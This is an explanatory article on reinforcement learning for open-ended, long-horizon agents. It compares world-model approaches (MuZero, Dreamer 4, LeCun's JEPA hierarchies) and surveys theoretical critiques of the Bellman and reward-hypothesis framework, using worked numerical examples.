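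Critic-free training avoids bootstrapping, in which a model learns values from its own estimates. GRPO uses only final rewards, and TRACE's frozen model never learns from its own estimates. Methods with critics can avoid bootstrapping too. The critics in MPO and in Shan and colleagues' work learn from final returns, as AlphaZero's value network did.

A language model might also have learned from text to judge how promising a situation is. Shan and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 to estimate another model's chance of solving a problem from its partial solution. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their much smaller trained critic. GPT-5 might be better at judging its own chances, but its general knowledge wasn't enough to predict another model's success as accurately as the critic did.

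The evidence favours estimating values in some form as tasks get longer, since methods that distinguish between turns usually beat GRPO. Pretraining still supplies most of the ability that Sutton wants an agent to gain from experience, and this makes success common enough to reinforce. Both GRPO and its refinements need several attempts from the same starting point, which is practical for a payroll program that developers can copy eight times but not for starting a company.

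## The case for planning inside a learned model of the world

An agent that had learned how customers, staff and rivals respond to its actions could predict the results of eight plans for a company and carry out only the best one. It wouldn't need to start the same company eight times to compare them. Supporters of world models, which are learned predictors of what follows from an action, think capable agents will have to work this way.

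Advocates of this approach disagree about how the agent should use its world model. DeepMind's MuZero and the Dreamer series use the model to learn values. Yann LeCun, who founded the company Advanced Machine Intelligence after leaving Meta, wants the agent to plan before each action and to use as little reinforcement learning as possible.

### Model-predictive control

Engineers have used models to plan the operation of refineries and chemical plants since the 1970s. In model-predictive control, a controller predicts the results of many possible sequences of H actions and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. It carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. For example, a heating controller might plan the next 12 hours every ten minutes. If an open window makes the room colder than predicted, the next plan starts from the actual temperature.

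The controller ignores everything after the 12 hours, so it would never order oil for next week. One remedy is to add an estimated value for the last predicted state:

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_H + γᴴ V(s_H)

This is the n-step target from TD learning, with predicted rewards in place of real ones. The longer the window, the more the target depends on the model and the less it depends on V.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. The heating controller needs the outdoor temperature but not the colour of the curtains. Deciding what to leave out is harder when nobody knows in advance what the agent will have to do.

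### MuZero's three learned functions

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, keeps only what affects reward. In place of the rules that AlphaZero searched with, it has three neural networks:

1. The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
2. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
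3. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each move and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

To choose a move, MuZero applies h once to the current position. It then searches much as AlphaZero does, except that g supplies the result of each move and f the value of each new hidden state. Suppose a line of three moves has predicted rewards of 0, 2 and 0 and ends in a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the line is worth 0 + 1.8 + 0 + 7.29 = 9.09, and MuZero includes this number in the average it keeps for the first move. MuZero searched 800 lines per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

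For training, MuZero takes a position from one of its past games and applies g to the five actions it really took next. It then adjusts all three networks to reduce

Σₖ ( reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ )

The reward error measures the difference between rᵏ and the real reward. The value error measures the difference between vᵏ and the final result in board games, or between vᵏ and ten real rewards plus a later value estimate in Atari games. The policy error measures the difference between pᵏ and how often the search tried each move. The sum has no term that compares the hidden state with the next screen or board.

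These three predictions are enough because the search uses nothing else. If they were correct for every sequence of actions, MuZero would choose the same moves as with a perfect simulator, even if nobody could reconstruct the board from its hidden state.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its median score on 57 Atari games was about 20 times a human player's. In Go, it kept improving when DeepMind gave it up to 100 times as long per move as in training, and it played as well as a version that searched with the real rules. In Atari, searching more than about 100 lines didn't help, and DeepMind suggested that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

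The drawback is that the model is useful only for the reward it learned from. A kitchen robot trained with a reward for clean plates might keep no information about the scissors in its hidden state. If someone then asked for the scissors, the robot would have to learn a new model. This is a minor problem in chess but a serious one for an agent whose goals keep changing.

### Dreamer's imagined experience

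Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, learns a model that predicts enough to reconstruct what the agent will see, so one model can serve several goals. Dreamer uses the model to train a policy and a critic on imagined experience beforehand, and doesn't search when it acts.

Training starts from a situation in the agent's records. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and the reward, and the process repeats for about 15 steps in the first three versions. The critic estimates the value of each imagined state. Dreamer then works backwards from the last state, whose target is simply V, and calculates a target for every earlier one:

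Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ ( (1−λ) V(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁ )

With λ = 0, Rₜ is the TD target. With λ = 1, it adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic only for the last state. Dreamer uses a λ in between. It moves the critic's estimates towards these targets and makes actions more likely if Rₜ turned out higher than V(sₜ).

The critic lets the agent account for rewards beyond the end of the imagined sequence. Dreamer 3's imagined sequences were only about 15 steps long, but with γ = 0.997 its discount horizon was 333 steps. After about 1,400 hours of play, it became the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data.

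### Dreamer 4 and the offline diamond task

A robot can't safely spend 1,400 hours learning by trial and error in someone's kitchen. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) therefore sets Dreamer 4 a harder version of the task, in which the agent has to learn from recordings alone, without practising in the game.

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, then find and smelt iron for a third. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI collected from paid players. They include the players' actions and a record of events such as crafting a pickaxe.

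Hafner and colleagues trained the system in three phases. First, they trained a model with 2 billion parameters to predict the video. Then they trained it to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards on 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or placing a furnace. Finally, they trained the policy and a critic on imagined sequences, with a penalty for straying far from the imitation policy. The paper gives no length for these sequences, but the clips used to train the model were at most 256 frames, or 12.8 seconds.

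The Dreamer 4 paper compares Dreamer 4 with four agents that only imitate. VPT, OpenAI's agent, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. The other three learned from the same recordings as Dreamer 4. One was trained from scratch, one started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one started from Dreamer 4's world model. Each agent played 1,000 games of 60 minutes, starting each game in a random world with no items.

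| Success rate (%) | VPT | From scratch | From Gemma 3 | From world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
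| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of its 1,000 games (0.7%), and no other agent found any. The last two columns isolate the effect of imagined practice. It made no difference to the easy steps but raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. In successful games, the agent also reached the pickaxe sooner, after 13.3 minutes instead of 17.0.

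But Dreamer 4 followed a route to the diamond that the researchers had planned. During each game, their program gave it 25 instructions in a fixed order, from mining logs to mining diamonds. These instructions mattered more than the imagined practice. Of two agents that both started from the world model, the one that received no instructions made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games, compared with 16.9% for the one that received them.

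Dreamer 4's critic couldn't have replaced the list of subgoals, because its discount horizon is 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. A diamond 24,000 steps away is worth only about 10⁻³¹ of its full value. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can improve short skills without practising them in the real environment, but not that learned values can organise a 20-minute project. Hafner and colleagues list the automatic discovery of subgoals as future work.

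Dreamer 4's world model was much better than its predecessors. A person playing inside it, with the model generating each frame, could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model generates each frame from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

It also needed surprisingly few recorded actions. Having actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours improved its predictions 85% as much as having them for all the hours on one measure of image quality, and 100% as much on another. This matters for open-ended goals because the internet is full of videos of people doing things, but hardly any record which muscles they moved.

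### Predicting objects instead of pixels

A successor, *Embodied Graph* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reduces what the model has to predict by representing the world as a small network of objects and their relations. Every 50 steps its agent, RWM, chooses an object to approach or act on, and a copy of Dreamer 3 carries out the movements. RWM found diamonds in 6.9% of games after 5 million steps of practice, while Dreamer 3 alone found none. RWM's rate is about ten times Dreamer 4's, but the two results aren't directly comparable because RWM practised in the game, started with the necessary tools and played a version in which blocks break faster.

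Wu and colleagues also tested the idea on a language-model agent, using 35 tasks on the administration pages of an online shop. The agent proposed several actions, and a second model chose between them. The pair completed 16 tasks without predictions, 18 with predicted screenshots, and 21 with RWM's predictions of which page elements would change. In one task, the agent had to find a customer by phone number and first proposed opening the filters. RWM predicted that this would leave the search box empty, so the second model chose to type the number instead.

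In earlier published tests, the agent completed 19 of these tasks on its own, so adding the second model seems to help only if it gets good predictions. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, which makes differences of two or three tasks weak evidence.

### LeCun's architecture and its critic

LeCun proposed his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He wants a model that learns mainly by observation and isn't tied to any reward. The agent can then plan for a new goal as soon as someone gives it that goal as an objective function to minimise.

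His models predict encodings of observations rather than pixels, because most details of a scene are unpredictable and irrelevant. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the next list from the current one and the action. If the encoder turned every observation into the same list, the forecast would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing about the world. Training therefore has to include a term that keeps the encodings varied.

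To act, the agent searches for the actions a₁ to a_H with the lowest predicted cost. In its simplest form, the total is

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_H) + critic(s_H)

Here C is a cost that the designers build in, such as pain or a low battery. The critic estimates the costs that will come after the planning window, and the agent trains it on remembered states and the costs that followed them.

If cost is negative reward, LeCun's critic is a value function with the sign reversed. His formula then matches the one for model-predictive control with an estimated value, apart from the discounting. So both camps accept that an agent needs an estimate of what happens after its plan ends, but they disagree about how it should learn to act. MuZero and Dreamer learn values and policies from large amounts of real or imagined trial and error. LeCun wants the agent to choose its actions by planning at decision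 time. He would use reinforcement learning only to correct the model or the critic when a plan turns out differently from the prediction.

LeCun also proposes planning with a hierarchy of models, in which the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. In his example, a traveller going from New York to Paris first decides to get to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to stand up from the chair, rather than planning the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. This resembles planning with options, except that the higher level specifies a state to reach and the lower level works out at run time how to reach it.

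Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a team that includes LeCun, built such a stack. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up, one prediction covers 5 steps of the environment at the lowest of four levels and 40 at the highest. The top level looks for a plan whose last predicted state is as close as possible to the goal:

minimise ‖ŝ_H − g‖²

where g is the encoding of an image of the goal. The first state in this plan becomes the goal for the level below, and the lowest level chooses the actual movements. After some of these movements, the agent looks again and replans.

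In a simulated maze, a four-legged agent reached its goal in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three, and it used less computation with three. The higher levels no longer contained information about the legs, but they still recorded the agent's location, which is needed to plan a route. However, adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%, and three levels did badly in a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train them.

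H-JEPA goes further than LeCun's proposal by having no critic, although its distance to the goal partly replaces one. If each step has a reward of -1 and the agent stops at the goal, the optimal value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining, and an ideal distance would equal that number. The lowest level's distance was a poor substitute because it was nearly the same everywhere except close to the goal. At higher levels, the distance rose steadily along the corridors.

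Zhang and colleagues tested this by planning only at the lowest level and changing only the distance measure. Using the second level's distance, the two-level model succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 18% for the separately trained one-level agent. LeCun's approach can do without reward and TD learning here, but the agent still needs a way to estimate how far it is from its goal.

Planning at decision time also takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* reports that H-JEPA starts from 25 to 800 random action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. It replaces these rounds with a network that proposes plans in one pass, then picks the best of several proposals. This network does much the same job as AlphaZero's policy network, so the two camps' systems are becoming more alike.

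### Results on robots

The strongest test on a real robot is in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which describes an earlier two-level system from Meta and New York University. The system's models learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings with no rewards. The researchers then gave a robot arm a single image of the finished task.

| Success rate | One level | Two levels |
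|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The one-level planner failed because it was greedy. To put a cup on the other side of a table, the arm first has to move to the cup and lift it, which can make the scene look less like the goal image. The two-level planner chose an intermediate state to aim for, such as holding the cup. π₀.₅, a robot model trained on about 77 times as much data, scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box. The comparison isn't exact because π₀.₅ received its goals in words rather than as an image.

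The researchers also compared planning with offline reinforcement learning in simulation, on the task of pushing a T-shaped block to a given position. The best of the value-learning methods they tried was HIQL, which also has two levels.

| Steps between start and goal | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL (learned values) | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| One-level planning | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| Two-level planning | 89% | 78% | 61% |

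Learned values did slightly better than one-level planning at the longest distance. They also did slightly better in large mazes (48% against 44%), but two-level planning reached 83% there. These results support LeCun's view, but 75 steps is a short task, and the higher-level model for the real robot was trained on clips of at most four seconds.

Evidence from varied real scenes is still limited to recordings. Zhang and colleagues applied H-JEPA to videos of robot arms in many different rooms and compared its plans with what human operators had done, but did not run the plans on a robot. At first the method failed completely because the model encoded the room, which was easy to predict, but not the arm. They had to add a training task in which the model predicted the action connecting two states.

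All these robots also need an image of the goal. *FF-JEPA* (2026) drops this requirement by learning subgoals from demonstrations of the task, although its results are preliminary and come from the block-pushing simulation. Neither method would be much use to someone who wants a good bicycle repair shop, since a photograph of a shop can't show whether the brakes it repairs are safe.

### How prediction errors grow

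The main objection to world models is that each prediction builds on the last, so small errors add up. Suppose a model misjudges a ball's position by 1 mm at every step, and the ball's motion multiplies any existing error by a factor L. After k steps the error is

1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹ mm

If L is 1, the error after 50 steps is 50 mm. If L is 1.1, as it might be when balls collide, the error is more than a metre. If L is 0.9, as it might be for a ball settling in a bowl, the error never exceeds 10 mm. So whether long predictions are possible depends on the world as well as on the model.

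Planning makes a model's prediction errors more harmful because it tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates. If 1,000 plans are all worth 0 and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 3.2. This is one reason to keep an agent close to the behaviour in its training data, as Dreamer 4's imitation penalty does.

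Wu and colleagues measured how errors grow when models predict 500 steps ahead in Minecraft without new observations from the game. Dreamer 3's error rose steadily, while RWM's stayed almost flat. Wu and colleagues divided each model's error by its error at the first step, because the two models predict different things. The comparison therefore shows that RWM's predictions deteriorate more slowly, but does not show whether they are more accurate after 500 steps.

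A common remedy is to stop predicting early and let a critic estimate the rest. Suppose γ = 0.99, the critic's estimates can be wrong by up to 10, and the model's predicted reward k steps ahead can be wrong by up to 0.002 × k. The worst-case error in a plan's value is then

| Steps predicted | From the model | From the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.04 | 9.15 |
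| 50 | 1.85 | 6.05 | 7.90 |
| 100 | 5.36 | 3.66 | 9.02 |
| No limit | 20.00 | 0.00 | 20.00 |

The best length here is about 50 steps. It would be longer with a better model and shorter with a better critic. Michael Janner and colleagues used this remedy in 2019 in a method called MBPO, which starts many short predictions from real states. On a simulated four-legged robot, it learned about as much in 300,000 steps as a leading method without a model did in 3 million. But short predictions help only if the critic is good, and a critic's errors can compound too.

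Another remedy is to predict further ahead in each step. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compared two models for predicting a robot scene two seconds ahead. The lower-level model needed up to 16 predictions in a row, while the higher-level model needed one. The lower-level model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the higher-level model from about 1.5 seconds. A hierarchy helps because each level makes the predictions it is better at. Still, success fell as goals got farther away for every method in the study, including the two-level planner.

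None of these studies measured prediction errors over hours or days. A model of a business could predict a month ahead in a single step, but it would have far fewer examples to learn from than a model that predicts each second. It would also have to predict events unlike any in its data, such as the arrival of a new competitor.

### General agents must have learned a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, so training without a model can't avoid the difficulty of predicting the world. Anyone who can see how such an agent acts on different goals can work out the transition probabilities of its environment.

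The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a worn bicycle breaks on one ride in four, and someone asks an agent to ride it 100 times, repairing it as necessary. The agent's first action commits it to one of two ways to succeed: the bicycle breaks at most k times, or it breaks more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 40. It will switch when k is around 25, so an observer can infer the probability of 1/4 from its choices, even if the agent has never calculated it.

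The theorem makes four assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also succeed at every goal with up to n successive subgoals at least 1−δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is a true transition probability, the estimate P̂ then satisfies

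|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for the bicycle is within 0.065 of the true value of 0.25. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one would yield an equally accurate estimate if it could handle goals with 901 subgoals. An agent that can pursue long-horizon goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

Rare events are an exception. For an accident with a probability of one in a thousand, the same agent's error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The agent might treat the accident as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned anything about the transition probabilities.

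An experiment with 20 states and five actions used trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The transition probabilities could still be recovered from these agents, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest.

The most restrictive assumption was that the agent sees its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it, and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. It also weakens the requirement on the agent, which now only has to handle goals that offer two alternatives.

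The theorem gives less support to the case for explicit world models than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains information about the world, not that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem would apply to a language model trained with GRPO as much as to MuZero, if the language model could reach enough goals. The goals in the proof are also close to direct tests of whether the agent knows certain probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent has to know them to do well. The theorem doesn't cover agents with one fixed goal, such as winning at Go.

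Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can be reliable over long horizons only where it can learn how things work, which is difficult in the real world because data are limited and many systems are unpredictable. They expect agents to need to learn some things while they act, and this learning can go no faster than the world responds. An agent that raised a repair shop's prices would have to wait months to find out how many customers the shop had lost, just as a human owner would.

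## The case that open-ended goals do not fit the Bellman framework

A better world model could help the owner of a repair shop predict how many customers she would lose by raising her prices, but not decide which facts about the town matter or how to weigh profit against safe brakes. Some researchers think these decisions are the main difficulty. The Bellman equation needs a state that includes everything relevant to the future and a reward that includes everything the designer wants, and an open-ended goal specifies neither. On this view, better algorithms would only solve the wrong problem more accurately. Most of these critics work on reinforcement learning and want to change its foundations rather than abandon it.

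### Beliefs in place of states

The cyclist in the first example could always see what condition her bicycle was in. Suppose she can't tell whether it is sound or worn and thinks each is equally likely. Before she decides what to do, she can spin the pedals and listen. A worn bicycle squeaks four times out of five, and a sound one squeaks once out of five. If she hears a squeak, the chance that the bicycle is worn rises to

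0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and if she hears nothing, it falls to 0.2.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the state, so it keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each state. After taking action a and observing o, it calculates a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

O(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing o if the new state is s′. The belief contains everything in the agent's past that helps to predict the future, so it satisfies the Markov condition. The Bellman equation then holds again, with beliefs in place of states:

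V∗(b) = maxₐ ( R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V∗(b′) )

Suppose, for simplicity, that the cyclist will see the bicycle's true condition from tomorrow on. By the values calculated earlier, riding today is worth 10.53 if the bicycle is sound and 6.03 if it is worn, while servicing it is worth 9.47 either way. She should therefore service it whenever the chance of wear is above 23%. Without listening, she would service it. If she listens and hears nothing, she can ride instead, which is worth 9.63. Listening first is worth 9.55 on average, 0.08 more than servicing the bicycle without listening.

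The Bellman equation needs no extra term for curiosity. Kaelbling et al. (1998) note that POMDPs do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that drives into a dead end and crashes has changed its position and also learned that the route is blocked.

### The cost of planning with beliefs

Beliefs are much harder to plan with than states. With a thousand possible states, a belief consists of a thousand probabilities, and there are infinitely many such beliefs. A planner could use the history of observations instead, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. If the cyclist hears either a squeak or silence each day, a complete 30-day plan has to specify an action for about 1.07 billion different histories. With full observation, planning the same month took at most 180 evaluations.

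*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) suggests that this gap is unavoidable. A computer can solve a fully observed MDP in polynomial time. A partially observed one with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. The paper also shows that an agent with limited memory and computation per decision most likely can't carry out an optimal policy, even after unlimited computation in advance, such as training.

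With an infinite horizon, the problem becomes undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. If rewards are discounted, a planner can ignore those beyond a distant horizon and still get arbitrarily close to the best return. Without discounting, even approximate versions of the problem are undecidable. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that even with a finite horizon, fast algorithms that guarantee a nearly optimal policy probably don't exist for several variants of the problem.

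These results are less damaging to value-based planning than they look. They concern the hardest cases and guarantees that cover every case. OpenAI Five, for example, beat the *Dota 2* world champions even though it could see only part of the map at a time. The limits also come from the problem itself, not from the Bellman equation, so a language model or a human manager faces them too.

A more practical difficulty is that if the state is everything that has happened so far, no state ever repeats. TD learning made good use of the delivery firm's data because parcels from different places passed through the same hub. With complete histories as states, the Bellman equation still holds, but the learner can combine experiences only if its network correctly identifies which histories are alike.

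### A world bigger than the agent

Exact beliefs also require the agent to know every state the world could be in. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in a 2024 paper on the "big world hypothesis" that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude more complex than the agent. According to Amii's summary of an earlier talk by Javed, such an agent couldn't represent the optimal value function even with unlimited data. Sutton considers the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. He told his interviewers at Sequoia Capital that what mattered to him at that moment was what they were thinking, which he couldn't learn from any synthetic data.

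An agent that can't represent the whole world can still adapt to the part it is in. Suppose a courier agent predicts how long deliveries will take but can store only one number. Deliveries take 10 minutes in the north of a city and 30 in the south, and the agent makes 50 deliveries in one district before moving to the other. Its best fixed prediction is 20 minutes, which is always wrong by 10, so its mean squared error is 100. If it instead moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards each new delivery time, the error is about 20 minutes just after each change of district but soon shrinks, and the mean squared error falls to about 22.

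Researchers call this tracking. It works here because the next delivery is usually like the last one. If the courier changed districts after every delivery, tracking would have a mean squared error of 123, which is higher than the fixed prediction's error. So the big world hypothesis implies continual learning only if the near future tends to resemble the recent past. This seems true of most of life. For example, a repair shop's customers this month are much like last month's.

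The courier may only need room for a second number, but *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where extra capacity never removes the problem. The agent is part of its environment, which could be Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white depending on their eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer program, so a finite patch of cells could be an agent. However large the patch is, the rest of the grid is larger, and the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states.

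Lewandowski and colleagues show that in their setting any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This result depends on the goal they give the agent, which they call interactivity. An agent with high interactivity behaves in ever more complex ways that it can still predict from its past. In their experiments, they measure how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction error compared with a copy that stops learning, so an agent that stops learning can't score well. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent running a repair shop has to keep learning, although such an agent probably does.

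Their experiments also suggest that current networks are badly suited to sustaining interactivity. Ordinary deep networks struggled to do so, while deep linear networks, which can represent only much simpler functions, sustained more interactivity as they got larger.

Such claims are hard to test in realistic environments. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) criticises existing test environments because their data change in unnatural ways and because they don't capture how much larger the world is than the agent.

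Sutton applies the argument to language models, whose weights don't change while people use them. One of his interviewers objected that these models keep memories of their users and learn within a conversation. This is a kind of tracking, and it may be enough for many tasks. But the model can adapt only through the text in its context, using concepts it learned in training.

### Learning without a final policy

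Judging a learning algorithm by its final policy is odd if the agent should never stop learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) traces this practice to how the field states its problems. The first dogma, the "environment spotlight", is that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. Algorithms such as Q-learning describe how an agent might learn but don't define what an agent is. The second is that learning means finding a solution, after which the agent can stop. The third is the reward hypothesis.

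They call on researchers to develop a standard model of agents to go with the MDP, though they don't offer one, and to study learning as endless adaptation. For the third dogma, they recommend being open to other ways of describing goals. They admit they don't yet know how to evaluate an agent when there is no optimal policy to compare it with. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also finds their idea of adaptation underdeveloped and looks to evolutionary algorithms for a fuller one.

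Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to evaluate continual-learning agents. They think four foundations of reinforcement learning have to change together, because each makes the others seem necessary.

| Usual foundation | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | The usual versions let an agent return to earlier states | History process: each observation can depend on everything before it |
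| Optimal policy or value function | Finding it would end the need to learn | Behaviour in response to experience |
| Expected sum of rewards | Estimating it requires restarts or reversible actions | Hindsight rationality |
| Test problems with episodes | They don't require continual learning | Environments with no resets and no obvious Markov state |

Hindsight rationality compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by changing its policies in some systematic way. An example of such a deviation, φ, is "always charge £40". The agent's regret for not adopting φ is

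regret(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( expected return from time t with φ − expected return from time t without φ )

Both returns start from the situation the agent actually reached at time t. Suppose a shop's pricing agent has expected returns of 10, 8 and 9 points from its situations in three successive months, and the fixed price would have given it 12, 7 and 11. Its regret is the average difference, (2 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1. The agent is hindsight rational if its regret approaches zero over time for every deviation in a chosen set.

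This measure doesn't assume that the environment is an MDP or that anyone can restart it. If the agent chooses its policies with enough randomness, it can estimate from its own experience what a deviation would have earned. But Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure can't rank agents, because two agents will end up in different situations.

Average regret can hide permanent damage, which is a serious weakness for open-ended goals. If the pricing agent bankrupts the shop in its first month, every policy earns nothing from then on. The agent's regret is therefore zero in each later month, and its average approaches zero. The expected sum of rewards, which Bowling and Elelimy want to replace, would include the whole loss. They also keep a large part of the Bellman framework, since their agent's goal is still a discounted sum of rewards.

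### Five axioms for a reward function

Whether a goal can always take that form is a separate question. Michael Bowling had addressed it in earlier work, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories, and ask when a reward function can represent them. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

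1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, for any C and any weighting of the coin.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
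5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each history h has a utility u(h), and that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. This already gives a kind of reward for each step, equal to the amount by which the step changes the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that happened before.

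The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Written with utilities, it is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) ( u(A) − u(B) )

where t·A is history A with the step t in front. If all five axioms hold, there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the identity Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ Gₜ₊₁ from which the Bellman equation follows, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also prove that no such reward function exists for a goal that breaks any of the axioms. They build on Silviu Pitis's 2019 argument that a fixed discount factor can't represent every preference we might consider rational.

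The fifth axiom is easy to break. Suppose the repair shop gives away one free repair a day, and the owner doesn't mind whether Ann or Ben gets it. But if Ann got yesterday's, the owner wants Ben to get today's. Her original preference between them was zero, and multiplying zero by any factor γ(t) can't produce a preference for Ben. Fairness over time depends on what has already happened, and a Markov reward can't depend on that history unless the state includes it.

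### Going the same way in both rooms

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some simple tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, including "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A two-room version shows why. A robot goes left or right in the first room and then, whichever way it went, left or right in the second. The designer will accept left-left or right-right, but not left-right or right-left.

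Let a be the reward in the first room and b the discounted reward in the second, with L or R for the direction. The four possible returns are

left-left: a_L + b_L  
right-right: a_R + b_R  
left-right: a_L + b_R  
right-left: a_R + b_L

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer chooses. Each room's reward is set without reference to the other room, but the task depends on the relation between the two rooms.

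Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. For any finite environment, though, a fast algorithm can find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

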